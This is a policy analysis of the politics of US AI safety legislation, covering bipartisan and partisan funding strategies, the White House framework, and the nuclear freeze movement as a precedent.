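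Few Republicans in Congress have put their names to AI safety legislation so far. In the House, Jay Obernolte, Celeste Maloy and Nathaniel Moran have each worked on a bill or draft with Democrats, though Obernolte has not backed the latest version of his. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation. An override would take about 30 House Republicans. Nearly all Republican senators voted in 2025 to let states keep regulating AI, but many of them could support states' rights without wanting a new federal regulator.

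### Paying for friends in both parties

Public First Action, whose network provided most of the outside support for Bores, supports candidates from both parties who want more oversight, rather than adopting his one-party approach. Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. McHugh reports that the group spent millions of dollars on Republicans in the 2026 elections.

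People who largely share Bores's aims raise this practical objection to making AI a Democratic cause. Scripps News found that spending linked to Leading the Future, the pro-industry network, had also helped both Democrats and Republicans. If supporters of regulation left Republican primaries to that network, Republicans in Congress would have even less reason to break with Trump.

The results so far are unimpressive. Most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost in November, in a very bad year for their party. But Public First Action doesn't necessarily need to win close races. A Republican in a safe seat who owes the network something could co-sponsor a bill for years, and would be more useful than another Democrat when the bill still needs 11 senators.

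Democratic activists can fairly reply that a Republican who wins with AI safety money also votes on healthcare, abortion and who controls the House. Most unions would not want to be associated with that, and Bores might lose partners if Who Decides began helping Republicans. It makes more sense for his group to organise Democrats while other organisations work with Republicans, though this depends on the Democratic campaign not making those organisations' work impossible.

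Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March legislative framework. Under that framework, Congress would protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Democrats could agree to much of this, and Bores's plan covers the first two. But none of the five deals with catastrophic risk. A party that passed only these measures could say it had regulated AI without requiring anyone to test a frontier model. Daniels also warned that constituents might not be satisfied.

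Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that supports compulsory audits, is more hopeful. She sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because states are passing their own laws, which adds to the pressure for a federal one. By this reasoning, partisan work in Democratic states makes a bipartisan deal in Washington more likely.

### Can it wait until 2029?

The strategy a person favors depends a good deal on how soon they expect the danger. Who Decides is preparing for the November 2028 election, so its agenda probably wouldn't produce a federal law before 2029. Jacob Coxon warned of catastrophe by the end of the decade. McHugh reports that some people in the community urging Carson to run for president think there is a chance that AI will kill or enslave humanity before the 2028 election. Anyone who takes that chance seriously should be willing to accept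 a weaker law that Trump would sign in 2027.

In early December, Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, launched a campaign modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks the Republicans now proposing to slow AI are the first of many.

The nuclear freeze movement is a somewhat encouraging precedent for a partisan cause. The Democratic Party adopted the freeze in its 1984 platform and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed the idea. Three years later Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 to 5. Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced him, and Mikhail Gorbachev also played a large part in the treaty. But a president who rejects his opponents' proposal can still do some of what they wanted, especially if he can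 present it as his own idea.

Trump might too. He went from talk of a "hoax" to a signed accord on auditing in about two weeks, and he has already given the technology a new name. Democrats who want a law before 2029 should probably let him take credit for it, which would be hard for candidates who plan to spend 2028 campaigning against him.

Bores could make this easier through the partners he is trying to recruit. A church network or parents' group that helps write the shared minimum agenda could put the same questions to Republican candidates under its own name. Who Decides would only have to word the agenda so that a Republican could sign it, and leave Trump out of the text. It would not have to fund the partners' outreach or endorse any Republican.
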